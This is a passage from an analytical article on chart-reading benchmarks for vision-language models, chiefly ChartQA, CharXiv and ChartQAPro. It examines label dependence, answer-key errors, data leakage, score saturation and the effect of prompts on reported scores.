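| Compare values | 72.5% | 80.0% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Check a fact about the whole chart, such as its maximum | 87.5% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Give a number | 74.0% | 32.5% | 82.0% | 15.0% |

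Both models did far worse when they had to work out a value from the axis. GPT-4V even fell below the coin-tossing score when checking single values, because it often gave the same verdict on the true and the false statement. Comparisons suffered much less, which makes sense, since the taller of two bars is just as visible without labels. (GPT-4o's apparent gain there is probably noise. The scores move in steps that suggest about 40 questions per task, for a margin of error of up to 15 points either way.)

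Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training an open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on their own charts, 85% of them unlabelled. Its average score rose from 28.7% to 43.7% on unlabelled charts and from 45.7% to 60.0% on labelled ones. The model got better at charts in general, but the gap between the two kinds barely narrowed, from 17.0 to 16.3 percentage points.

These charts come from a different collection, so they don't show how much ChartQA scores depend on labels. Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring this in *Unraveling the Truth*. They redrew ChartQA's test charts from the underlying data tables in dozens of styles, using the plotting library Matplotlib. Human reviewers checked that people could still answer the questions from the new charts. The team also tightened the scoring rule so that years had to match exactly.

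The table below gives their results for charts with more than one data series, such as grouped bars. A simple question asks for one value, while a complex question takes several steps to answer. Each score is based on 100 questions.

| Version of the chart | Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple | GPT-4o, simple | Gemini 1.5 Flash, complex | GPT-4o, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% | 71% | 82% |
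| Redrawn, values printed on the bars | 83% | 89% | 68% | 74% |
| Redrawn, plain | 67% | 43% | 55% | 46% |
| Redrawn with a logarithmic scale | 38% | 41% | 55% | 45% |
| Redrawn as stacked bars | 36% | 28% | 47% | 38% |

On simple questions, GPT-4o lost more than half its accuracy when the team redrew the charts in a plain style without printed values, and regained all of it when they printed the values on the bars. The drop therefore came mostly from the missing numbers rather than the new style. Charts with a single data series showed the same pattern, with GPT-4o scoring 94% on the originals, 43% on the plain redraws and 91% on the redraws with values on the bars.

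The plain redraws also separated the two models. On the original charts, Gemini leads by five points on simple questions, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions. On the plain redraws, it leads by 24 points, well outside that margin. ChartQA's data and questions could still distinguish these models, provided the answers weren't printed on the charts.

The scoring rule may account for part of the drop. For a bar with a value of 10 on an axis that runs to 100, the answer must be within 0.5, which is two pixels on a plot 400 pixels tall. In a stacked bar, the reader has to make two such readings and subtract one from the other. People might struggle with this too, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't give human scores for the redrawn charts, so it's unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

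### Newer models on redrawn charts

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now old models, and nobody seems to have repeated either label experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The closest experiment is in *Chartographer* (2026), where Jiang, Hwang and colleagues redrew charts from ChartQA and two harder benchmarks and tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A vision-language model converted each chart into a data table and plotting code, compared the redrawn chart with the original, and made up to five revisions. Human reviewers handled the difficult cases. The final sample had 440 questions, about 150 of them from ChartQA's validation set, which is separate from the test set but comes from the same sources.

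The nine proprietary models averaged 91.6% on the original ChartQA charts and 92.2% on the copies. GPT-4o rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, although the plain redraws in the earlier experiment had halved its accuracy. The obvious difference is that Jiang and colleagues tried to reproduce each chart faithfully, including any labels the question depended on. Together, the two experiments suggest that GPT-4o relied on the labels rather than on familiarity with the exact images.

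It is unclear whether the newest models would still lose as much without labels, but they probably still have some weakness there. Jiang and colleagues took ChartMuseum charts that a model had already answered questions about correctly, changed the data, and asked the same questions again. The models did best when the answer was in the printed text, and worse when it depended on the drawing.

The experiment also supports the view that the Qwen team's score of 59.7% for GPT-5 reflects answer format rather than poor chart reading. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was equivalent to the answer key, so wording and format mattered much less. GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1 both scored 92.7%. GPT-5 wasn't in the experiment, but it was released between those two models.

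### Mistakes in the answer key

If part of ChartQA's answer key is wrong, a model that scores 92% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. No audit seems to have given an error rate for the whole test set, and existing figures are easy to mistake for one.

The crowd workers disagreed on roughly one answer in five, but Masry and colleagues settled the mismatches by hand, so the error rate in the final answer key should be well below that. The key could still contain mistakes that two workers both made. Similarly, the share of invalid machine-generated questions was measured before the team cleaned the test set. Some mistakes in the key also don't affect scores, because under the 5% rule a right answer still counts when the number in the key is slightly wrong.

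*DatBench* audited only the 57 questions that all of its small models missed. GPT-5.2 rejected 36 of them, 25 for a wrong answer in the key, 19 for ambiguity and one for illegibility, with some rejected for more than one reason. The other 21 passed, so the small models really did get those wrong. GPT-5.2 may also have made mistakes.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had people clean and sort the whole test set before their experiments. The categories in their final table add up to 2,373 questions, 127 fewer than the original 2,500. They don't say why the other questions dropped out, and some may have been duplicates, because the count includes only unique pairs of question and chart. The 5% drop is therefore not necessarily an error rate.

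Indirect evidence suggests that errors in the answer key are not the main reason models score below 100%. For the redrawn charts in *Chartographer*, a program computed the answers from the data, so mistakes in the original key should have mattered less. If those mistakes had lowered scores much, models should have scored clearly higher on the redrawn charts than on the originals, but the difference was 0.6 points. This evidence is weak because the sample was small, ambiguous questions stayed ambiguous, and the reconstruction could introduce new errors.

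### Practice and leaked answers

Training on ChartQA's public training questions is legitimate, and it teaches a model what kinds of charts and questions to expect. Leakage, by contrast, means that the test questions and their answers get into the training data, so a model can score well without having learned anything about charts. This is possible because ChartQA's test answers have been public since 2022.

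Training on ChartQA's own questions already raised scores a lot in 2022. In tests by Masry and colleagues, VL-T5 scored 21.0% on ChartQA after training only on PlotQA, and 41.6% after training on ChartQA's training set. Their VisionTaPas model went from 32.0% to 45.5% in the same comparison. Most of that gain came from the machine-generated questions, where VisionTaPas rose from 38.8% to 61.4%. On the human-written questions, it rose only from 25.1% to 29.6%.

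The results of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also show this imbalance. MatCha, a small chart-specific model, scored 91.4% on simple machine-generated questions about single-series charts, matching Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 57.0% on simple human-written questions about the same kind of chart. GPT-4o scored 94.2% and 88.6% on the same two sets. The team's explanation is that the chart-specific models had been trained on similar question formats. If so, MatCha's 91.4% reflects practice with one style of question more than an ability to look up values, because the human-written questions also ask for single values.

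Testing for leakage is harder, because developers of proprietary models don't generally publish their training data. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried giving the models 400 of the questions with blank images instead of charts. Gemini 1.5 Flash got none right and GPT-4o got 6, while the much smaller Qwen-VL got 54. The team saw these correct answers as a sign of possible leaks. Some may be, but a model can also guess, especially when the answer is "yes" or "no". A score near zero also doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test, since a question such as "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" doesn't identify the chart it refers to.

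In a better test, Jiang and colleagues made ten variants of each redrawn chart, with the same design but different data, and computed the new answers. They then looked at the variants of charts that a model had originally answered correctly. A model that had memorised the original answer should tend to repeat it, even though the chart no longer supports it.

| Source of the charts | Models | New answer, correct | New answer, wrong | Old answer, now wrong |
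|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

The proprietary models almost never repeated the old answer on ChartQA. They did so far more often on ChartMuseum, which is newer and has had less time to leak into training data, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. A model can also repeat the old answer because it fails to notice what changed in the drawing, and ChartMuseum's questions depend much more on the drawing. The last column is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on memorised answers than as an estimate.

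The results show that these models don't need memorised answers to score around 90% on charts of this kind. The models may still have seen ChartQA's questions, since a model could have memorised an answer and still read the new chart correctly. The charts also came from the validation set, so the results would not reveal leakage confined to the test set, although training data that included one public set could easily include the other.

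### Mastery of a narrow task

This supports a more favourable view of saturation, that the leading models score above 90% on ChartQA because they have learned the task it tests. The task is narrow, since models only have to look up values in bar, line and pie charts, where the values are often printed, and do a little arithmetic with them. A benchmark for a narrow task has served its purpose once models can do the task, and Akhtar and colleagues don't count such saturation as a problem.

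The scores on changed data fit this view well. GPT-5.4 scored 92.7% on the original ChartQA charts and 91.6% on the variants, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.7% and 90.5%. Neither drop is statistically reliable. Some older models did lose ground. GPT-4.1, for example, had a modest drop from 92.7% to 86.9%.

Small models also did well on the variants. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, which matches much larger models from its family on ChartQA, scored 90.7% on the original charts and 88.2% on the variants, so memorization explains little of its score. GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4 both scored 91.7% on the variants, but on ChartMuseum's original charts the mini model scored 48.6% and the full model 70.4%. Both can do ChartQA's task, but ChartQA doesn't measure how much more the full model can do.

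But the skill may not extend far beyond familiar-looking charts. The variants kept the layout, style and question of the original, so they don't address Huang and colleagues' objection that a model can learn the visual styles of ChartQA's four websites. When Jiang and colleagues changed the data in ChartMuseum's charts, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70.4% to 55.4%, although it had not dropped on faithful copies with the original data.

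GPT-4o's score dropped by about 40 points on Huang and colleagues' 103 new questions about charts from ChartQA's training set. This result is the hardest to reconcile with mastery, because a model that had mastered even this narrow collection of charts should have done better, unless the new questions were unusually hard. Jiang and colleagues changed the numbers but mostly kept the original questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether 2026 models would do better on new questions about the old charts.

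## CharXiv: charts from scientific papers

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), most of them at Princeton University, built CharXiv from figures in scientific papers. These figures vary much more in appearance than ChartQA's charts. The name CharXiv is a play on arXiv, the website where many scientists post their papers.

### The charts and the questions

The team downloaded papers posted between January 2020 and September 2023 in eight subjects, including physics, biology and economics. Most figures in these papers are diagrams or pictures rather than charts, so a program first picked out figures that resembled charts in existing benchmarks. Graduate students then looked at ten candidates at a time and chose one that looked different from their earlier picks. The team dropped near-duplicates and blurred or badly labelled charts, leaving 2,323. Many have several panels, or mix chart types in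 one panel.

Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, based on 19 fixed templates, about basic features such as titles, axis labels and legends. One of the four is unanswerable, and the correct response to it is "Not Applicable". The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes the scores of 37 models on CharXiv's public questions. One of these questions is "What is difference between consecutive numerical tick values on the x-axis?" On one chart the answer is 0.2, and 78% of the models got it right. On another chart, the same question about the y-axis has the answer "Not Applicable", which is correct when the tick labels are words or the steps between them vary. Only 51% of the models got that one right.

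The fifth question requires reasoning and is different for every chart. Graduate students wrote it themselves or adapted one of ten suggestions from GPT-4V. A sample from a chart about quantum cryptography asks roughly how much the "key rate" differs between n = 10^7 and n = 10^15 when the error rate is zero. The model has to find the key rate for each value of n at zero error and subtract one from the other, which gives 0.6. This doesn't require knowing what a key rate is. Six of the 37 models got this right, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Reka Flash answered 0.2.

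Scientific charts are full of symbols that a model can type in several ways, such as a Greek letter or its name, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark each response right or wrong against the answer key instead of requiring an exact match. When people marked 400 responses from four models, they agreed with GPT-4o 98.5% of the time. A model therefore shouldn't lose points for putting its answer in a full sentence, as it can on ChartQA.

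The team published the answers for 1,000 charts and kept those for the other 1,323 private. Nearly all reported scores are for the charts with public answers. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, uses these charts by default, and Meta's *muse spark eval methodology* describes a run on 1,000 reasoning questions.

### A stress test of older benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models that score well on older chart benchmarks still do so after small changes. They took 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA and made two altered versions by hand. For the first, they wrote new questions about the same charts, departing from the old templates. For the second, they kept the question types but replaced the charts with ones of similar complexity from scientific papers. They then compared proprietary models with open models trained on the training questions from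 DVQA and ChartQA.

Most of the open models did much worse on both altered versions. SPHINX V2 dropped the most, from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions. The proprietary models scored about the same as before. With 174 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test can't detect small losses. But SPHINX V2's drop of 34.5 points is far too large to be chance.

The proprietary models serve as a control, because they should have scored lower too if the new questions had simply been harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that the open models' training data was too similar to the original tests. I'm a little more cautious, because harder questions can lower a weak model's score without lowering a strong one's, so difficulty may explain part of the drop.

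The result also contrasts with that of Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o scored 40 points lower on their new questions about ChartQA charts. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on who writes the new questions.

### Scores at release

The table gives scores on the public questions. Wang and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months after the release in June 2024.

| | Descriptive | Reasoning |
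|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4V | 79.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.7% | 32.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.1% | 31.8% |
| InternVL Chat V1.5 (best open model at release) | 58.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o without the chart | 19.9% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score about the same on the descriptive questions, but Claude leads by 13 points on the reasoning questions. With 1,000 reasoning questions and scores around 50%, a gap of 4.4 points is enough to be reliable. Claude leads by at least 11 points whether the answer is a word or a number, and whether or not the answer has to appear on the chart.

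The descriptive questions separated the weaker models better than the reasoning questions did. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku both did badly on reasoning, where they were 0.4 points apart, but they were almost nine points apart on description. Nearly all the models struggled with one descriptive task, counting all the labelled ticks on both axes. People got 93% of these questions right and GPT-4o got 60%, but 20 of the 24 models in the original comparison scored below 10%, not much better than the 5% GPT-4o got by guessing without the chart.

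Like EvoChart-QA, CharXiv separated models that ChartQA had placed close together. The ChartQA scores below are the ones given earlier, from several sources.

| Model | ChartQA | CharXiv, descriptive | CharXiv, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 81.4% | 60.5% | 31.6% |
| ChartGemma | 80.2% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9% | 16.9% | 11.7% |

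The chart-specific models TinyChart, ChartGemma and ChartAssistant did about as well on CharXiv's reasoning questions as GPT-4o did when it wasn't given the charts. This may be partly because such narrowly trained models handle unfamiliar instructions poorly.

### From 47% to about 90%

Most later scores on the reasoning questions come from the models' developers, often through websites that collect them. Kellogg (2025) transcribed the score for Gemini 3 Pro from a Google model card that later went offline. *Life After Llama*, an article about Meta's release of Muse Spark in April 2026, gives scores for that model and GPT-5.4. LLM Stats lists scores for Anthropic's models, and LLM Reference, a similar site, covers the second half of 2026. Some developers let the model use tools, such as code that enlarges part of the image.

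| Date | Model | Reasoning score | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o | 47.1% | No | Wang and colleagues |
| By October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.2% | No | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.4% | Not stated | Kellogg |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | Not stated | *Life After Llama* |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 86.4% | Not stated | *Life After Llama* |
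| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | Yes | LLM Stats |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.2% | Yes | LLM Stats |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.4% | Unclear | LLM Reference |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89.0% | No | LLM Reference |

The best score rose by 34 points in the first 17 months and by another 12 points in the next six months. Tools may not account for much of the later rise, since ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro scored 85.4% without them and 86.4% with them.

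The biggest single jump came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It scored over 14 points higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 78.9%, according to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card in *Claude Mythos Preview*. CharXiv's public answers had been online for almost two years by then, so leakage is an obvious worry. In *Section 6*, hugobowne reports that Anthropic checked CharXiv and two other benchmarks specially for leaked answers, and argued that memorisation did not explain the model's gains overall.

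Two scores reported in the summer of 2026 look higher but need careful reading. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), the data company Surge AI's paper on its own chart benchmark, gives a top score of 93% for July. Its table labels the scores "no tools", but Mythos Preview's score with tools also rounds to 93%, so the two may be the same result. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written data, lists a top score of 95.3% in August. That is an average over all 5,000 public questions, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, and four-fifths of those are descriptive. A model that got 98% of the descriptive questions right would need only 84.5% on the reasoning questions to average 95.3%. A model that got 95.5% of the descriptive questions right, as Seed2.1-Pro did, would need 94.5%. The Mercor figure is therefore not evidence that reasoning scores have risen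 above 93%.

By late 2026, the reasoning questions were separating the leaders less well. Near 90%, two models need to be about 2.6 points apart to be ranked reliably. LLM Stats reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.9% with tools, 1.1 points below its predecessor, which is too small a gap to tell whether the newer model reads charts better or worse. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.1 were 0.6 points apart. Five other models on LLM Reference's list, from 82.5% to 85.4%, were also too close to rank. These developers also used different models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, which adds some uncertainty to any comparison.

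The reasoning questions thus stayed useful for roughly two years, about as long as ChartQA did.

### Passing the human score

Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4%, just above the human score of 80.5%. That lead means little on its own because it is smaller than the human score's margin of error. The human results across answer types add up to 805 correct answers out of 1,000, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way.

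More importantly, a careful reader could score higher than the participants' 80.5% on the reasoning questions. The participants saw the same questions and instructions as the models, and they missed 8% of the descriptive questions, which mostly ask for things that anyone who can read a chart can find, like an axis title. Wang and colleagues suspect that the participants made slips and that the automatic marking had faults, and both seem likely. Later models also got many more of the reasoning questions right, so most of the 195 that people missed probably have an answer that a reader can find.

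A model that scores above 80.5% therefore makes fewer errors than these participants did under these conditions. It may still be less accurate than a scientist who takes time to check an answer. Nobody has measured the highest achievable score on CharXiv, though Garre and colleagues say many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks come from faulty answer keys.

### Mercor's unpublished extension

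Mercor has also written new CharXiv questions that it doesn't publish. Mercor gives these scores:

| Model | Public questions | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |

The four models with both scores lost between 9 and 12 points. The drop could be due to leakage, to tuning on the public set or similar material, or to the new questions being harder. Mercor doesn't explain on its leaderboard or methodology page how it made the new questions, and it gives no human score for the extension.

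A different mix of questions would also explain the drop well. Mercor's public score mostly reflects descriptive questions. If the extension consists mainly of reasoning questions, scores should fall even if nothing has leaked and the new questions are no harder than the old ones. GPT-5.4 scored 82.8% on the public reasoning questions in the April comparison and 82.7% on the extension. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 88.4% and 86.4%. These are only two models, and the testing conditions differed, but neither lost close to ten points relative to its score on the public reasoning questions.

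Comparing a model's scores on the CharXiv questions whose answers are public with its scores on those whose answers are private is a cleaner test for leakage, because the same team made both sets in the same way. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 47.1% on the public reasoning questions and 47.0% on the private ones. If a 2026 model scored 90% on the public set and 80% on the private set, leakage or tuning would be the likely cause.

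Scores were lower on the extension, but the models were no further apart. Four of the five scored within 0.2 points of each other on the hidden questions, compared with a range of 2.5 points for the same four on the public questions.

Muse Spark 1.1's lead of 3.5 points is harder to judge. Judged by overall scores, a lead of that size would need about 800 questions to be reliable, and Mercor's similar extensions of other benchmarks are much smaller. *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* lists 89 new tasks, and the *SWE Atlas* page lists 50. Its 86.4% score also matches what the original Muse Spark scored on the public reasoning questions in April. That may be a coincidence, but a mix-up is also possible because Muse Spark 1.1 is the only model on the list without a public score from Mercor.

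Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Off-the-shelf data* page advertises datasets that AI developers can license for training, including expanded versions of public benchmarks. A leaderboard on which models do well on public questions but worse on Mercor's own is good advertising for these datasets. The licensing also creates a practical problem, because a developer that licenses the data may train on questions much like those in the extension, even if the test questions stay secret.

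### Which questions separate models

The Stanford AIMS Lab's data can be analyzed question by question. The 37 models in the data form 666 pairs, and a question separates a pair when one model gets it right and the other doesn't. The last column below is calculated from the share of models that answered correctly.

| Sample question, paraphrased | Kind | Models right | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
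| Name the labels in the legend, in order | Descriptive | 0% | 0 |
| Which panel in the bottom row has the highest bar? | Reasoning | 8% | 102 |
| How much do two key rates differ? | Reasoning | 16% | 186 |
| Which of the methods loses more accuracy over nine sessions? | Reasoning | 27% | 270 |
| What is the step between ticks? (not applicable) | Descriptive | 51% | 342 |
| How many labels does the legend have? | Descriptive | 86% | 160 |

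A question separates the most pairs of models when about half the models get it right. For these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, those were mostly descriptive questions. This no longer holds in 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 98.3% on the descriptive questions in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and the results of two models that both score that high can differ on at most 3.4% of those questions. The reasoning questions, which most of the 2024 models got wrong, are likely to separate newer models. But they make up only a fifth of the public set, so an average over all 5,000 questions hides most of the difference between models on reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 13 points on reasoning but by less than three points in Stanford's overall scores.

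Stronger models don't always do better on hard questions. When asked which panel had the highest bar, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mini-Gemini HD Yi 34B, which ranks 22nd overall, answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks first, got it wrong.

Two of the twelve sample questions on the page have doubtful grades. No model got credit for the legend question, though Reka Flash gave the three labels from the answer key in the right order. The key has a stray quotation mark in front of one label, which may be why the judge marked the answer wrong. On another question, where the answer is "Yield", Claude 3 Opus and Phi-3-Vision both answered "yield", but only Claude got credit. Twelve samples are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole benchmark. But when the leading models are less than a point apart, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.1 were in October, ten such grades out of 1,000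 would be enough to change their order.

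## ChartQAPro: more sources and more kinds of question

CharXiv's charts all come from scientific papers. *CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ChartQA by the same lead author, Ahmed Masry, uses charts made for the general public, many of them from newspapers. It has 1,341 charts and 1,948 questions, including kinds of question that ChartQA lacks, such as multiple choice, conversations and questions that can't be answered from the chart.

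### The charts and where they came from

About three-quarters of the charts come from the web. The team started with 41,000 images from earlier projects, which had searched Google Images and 157 websites. The team picked about 800 by hand for variety and added 200 infographics, which mix charts with pictures and text. Most of the other charts come from Tableau Public, a site where people share dashboards (screens that show several charts and key figures together), and from the Pew Research Center. The team left out Pew's simplest bar and line charts. Dashboards and infographics make up a third of the benchmark, and most of the rest are ordinary bar and line charts.

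Masry and colleagues reported 157 sources in the April 2025 preprint but 99 in the published version. The larger number counts the websites on their initial list. Even 99 is approximate, because the largest entry in their table of sources is "Google", with 276 charts, presumably search results whose original publishers the team didn't record. Most of the other entries are news organisations, and few supplied more than 20 charts. This variety largely answers the objection that a model can do well on ChartQA by learning the house styles of four websites.

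To measure visual variety, the team used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar images get similar vectors. The distance between two images with vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The average distance over all pairs of images is 0.53 for ChartQAPro, 0.26 for ChartQA and 0.27 for CharXiv.

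ChartQAPro is clearly more varied by this measure, but CharXiv scores almost the same as ChartQA, which is odd because CharXiv's makers chose charts that looked different from one another. CLIP may respond mostly to broad differences, such as between a colourful infographic and a plain graph, and much less to differences between two scientific plots. The measure is also a poor guide to difficulty, since CharXiv is much harder for models than ChartQA.

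### The questions

More than half of the questions (1,081) are short-answer questions like ChartQA's, though usually with more steps. The other kinds are:

- Conversational (311). The model sees earlier questions and answers about the chart and has to answer the next question, which may refer back to them. One conversation moves from the event behind a spike in tweets to whether "this" is the largest peak in the graph.
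- Fact-checking (244). The model judges a claim, such as that one games console sold exactly a sixth as many units as another.
- Multiple choice (214), with four options.
- Hypothetical (98). The question changes something on the chart, for example by asking what a percentage would be if it fell by ten points.

Some questions have no answer on the chart, and the correct response is "unanswerable". The published scores imply that these are about 19% of the questions, or roughly 370. About another 13% come with a paragraph of text, which may contain part or all of the answer.

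Nine members of the team wrote the first questions. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude draft more, removed those that were too simple and rewrote unclear ones. The ChartQAPro paper describes the questions as "human-written", though many may have started as model drafts. Models from the same three families were later tested on the benchmark, and nobody has checked whether a model does better on questions it drafted.

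### Changes to the scoring

ChartQAPro keeps ChartQA's 5% tolerance for most numbers but requires an exact match for years, which fixes the old rule's best-known flaw. Multiple-choice and fact-checking answers must also match exactly. If the answer is a list, each correct item earns partial credit.

Other text answers can earn partial credit. The score depends on how many single-letter edits would turn the response into the answer in the key:

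$$1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer answer}}$$

A model that answers "Female" when the key has "Females" gets 6/7 of a point, where ChartQA would have given it nothing. But because the formula compares only spelling, "increase" earns 0.75 points when the right answer is "decrease", which differs in two of its eight letters. How often this happens is unknown, and it affects only questions with text answers.

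Scores still depend on the form of the response. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, scored 11.1% when the prompt asked for the answer alone, because it kept writing explanations. It scored 25.4% when the prompt asked for reasoning first.

### Scores at release

The team tested 21 models with three prompts, asking for the answer alone, for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and for a short Python program that computes the answer. The ChartQA scores in the table are published figures from several sources, and most of them were given earlier.

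| Model | ChartQA | Answer only | Step by step | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.5% | 43.6% | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 46.9% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 43.0% | 46.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 37.7% | 41.7% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.4% | 35.6% | 37.2% | 18.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | – | 35.7% | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
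| ChartGemma | 80.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| ChartInstruct-Llama2 | – | 4.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A graduate student answered 50 questions of each kind and averaged 85.0% across the five kinds. The models' overall scores give more weight to the kinds with more questions, and weighting the student's results the same way gives about 84%. One person's answers to 250 questions give only a rough idea of how well people do, but the student clearly scored far above every model.

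ChartQAPro separated the models well overall. With 1,948 questions and scores near 50%, a gap of about 3.1 points or more is reliable. Among the top six models in the step-by-step results, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are closer than this, at 2.2 points apart.

Part of the gap between open and proprietary models on ChartQAPro comes from model size. Masry and colleagues say that open models seemed to match proprietary ones on ChartQA, where Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.5%, but lag well behind on ChartQAPro, where the best open model scored 37.2%. However, the Qwen2.5-VL model that scored 89.5% has 72 billion parameters, and the team tested no open model with more than 12 billion. The best open model they tested, Qwen2-VL-7B, was already about seven points behind Claude on ChartQA, and the gap grew to almost 19 points on ChartQAPro.

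### The effect of the prompt

Claude gained 12 points when prompted to reason step by step, more than the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash under any of the three prompts. Claude ranked first with that prompt, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead with the other two, by 3.3 and 3.4 points, just outside the margin of error.

The prompt also affects how much better ChartQAPro separates Claude from GPT-4o. The two models were 4.8 points apart on ChartQA. On ChartQAPro, the gap is 14.1 points when they reason step by step but only 5.9 when they give just the answer. The larger gap is probably more relevant to current models, which usually reason before answering.

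Later comparisons can mislead if they use the answer-only scores. *Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 41.3% to 47.7% on ChartQAPro, averaged over the five kinds of question. That puts the small open model slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 46.6%. But Claude's figure is close to the average of its answer-only scores in the original ChartQAPro paper, and GPT-4o's 38.3% exactly matches its own answer-only average. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude averages 57.4%, which is 9.7 points above the trained Qwen model.

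### A small gap that hides two large ones

With step-by-step reasoning, Claude scores only slightly higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash overall because two larger gaps nearly cancel out. Claude leads by 6.2 points on answerable questions (57.6% against 51.4%), but Gemini leads by 15.2 points on unanswerable ones (63.1% against 48.0%). Both gaps are well outside the margin of error.

The unanswerable questions partly measure how readily a model declines to answer. A model that often responds "unanswerable" does well on them but loses points on the rest. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, got 53.9% of the unanswerable questions right, more than Claude did, but only 31.4% of the others. Recognizing that a chart doesn't contain the answer is a useful skill, but it is different from reading values off the chart, so publishing the two scores separately would be more informative than publishing only the average.

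### The collapse of the chart-specific models

TinyChart and ChartGemma scored above 80% on ChartQA, but on ChartQAPro neither they nor ChartInstruct, another small chart-specific model, reached 14% with any prompt.

Part of the collapse came from the models' trouble with longer instructions, not from the charts. ChartGemma and TinyChart had learned to answer short questions about a chart. With the answer-only prompt, ChartGemma got none of the multiple-choice questions right and 1.2% of the fact-checking ones. Guessing would score much higher, so the model evidently wasn't giving its answers in the required form. TinyChart's score fell from 15.3% on questions without an accompanying paragraph to 0.4% on questions with one.

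Unfamiliar instructions may not be the only problem, though. ChartGemma scored only 6.9% to 12.7% on the short-answer questions, the kind most like those in ChartQA. The ChartQAPro team suspects that the models learned the particular charts and questions in their training data too closely.

Training a model on charts doesn't always have this effect. The 11-billion-parameter model that Soarez and colleagues trained scored 38.9% on ChartQAPro when it gave only the answer and 40.7% when it reasoned step by step. It led ChartGemma by only 2.5 points on ChartQA but by about 30 on ChartQAPro. Models with similar ChartQA scores can therefore differ widely on the newer test, even if some of the difference comes from how well they follow instructions.

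### Where the difficulty comes from

The strongest models scored slightly higher on ChartQAPro's dashboards and infographics than on its ordinary charts, so the crowded layouts don't explain these models' drop from ChartQA. In the step-by-step results, Claude scored 54.6% on ordinary charts, 57.4% on dashboards and 59.3% on infographics, and the scores of GPT-4o and both Gemini models followed the same order. Qwen2-VL-7B scored a few points lower on dashboards and infographics than on ordinary charts. The ordinary charts in ChartQAPro are more complex than ChartQA's, and the questions take more steps, but nobody has tested the two causes separately, for instance by asking simple questions about the new charts.

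The results by kind of question give some more clues. The models' scores here are again for step-by-step reasoning.

| Kind of question | Graduate student | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
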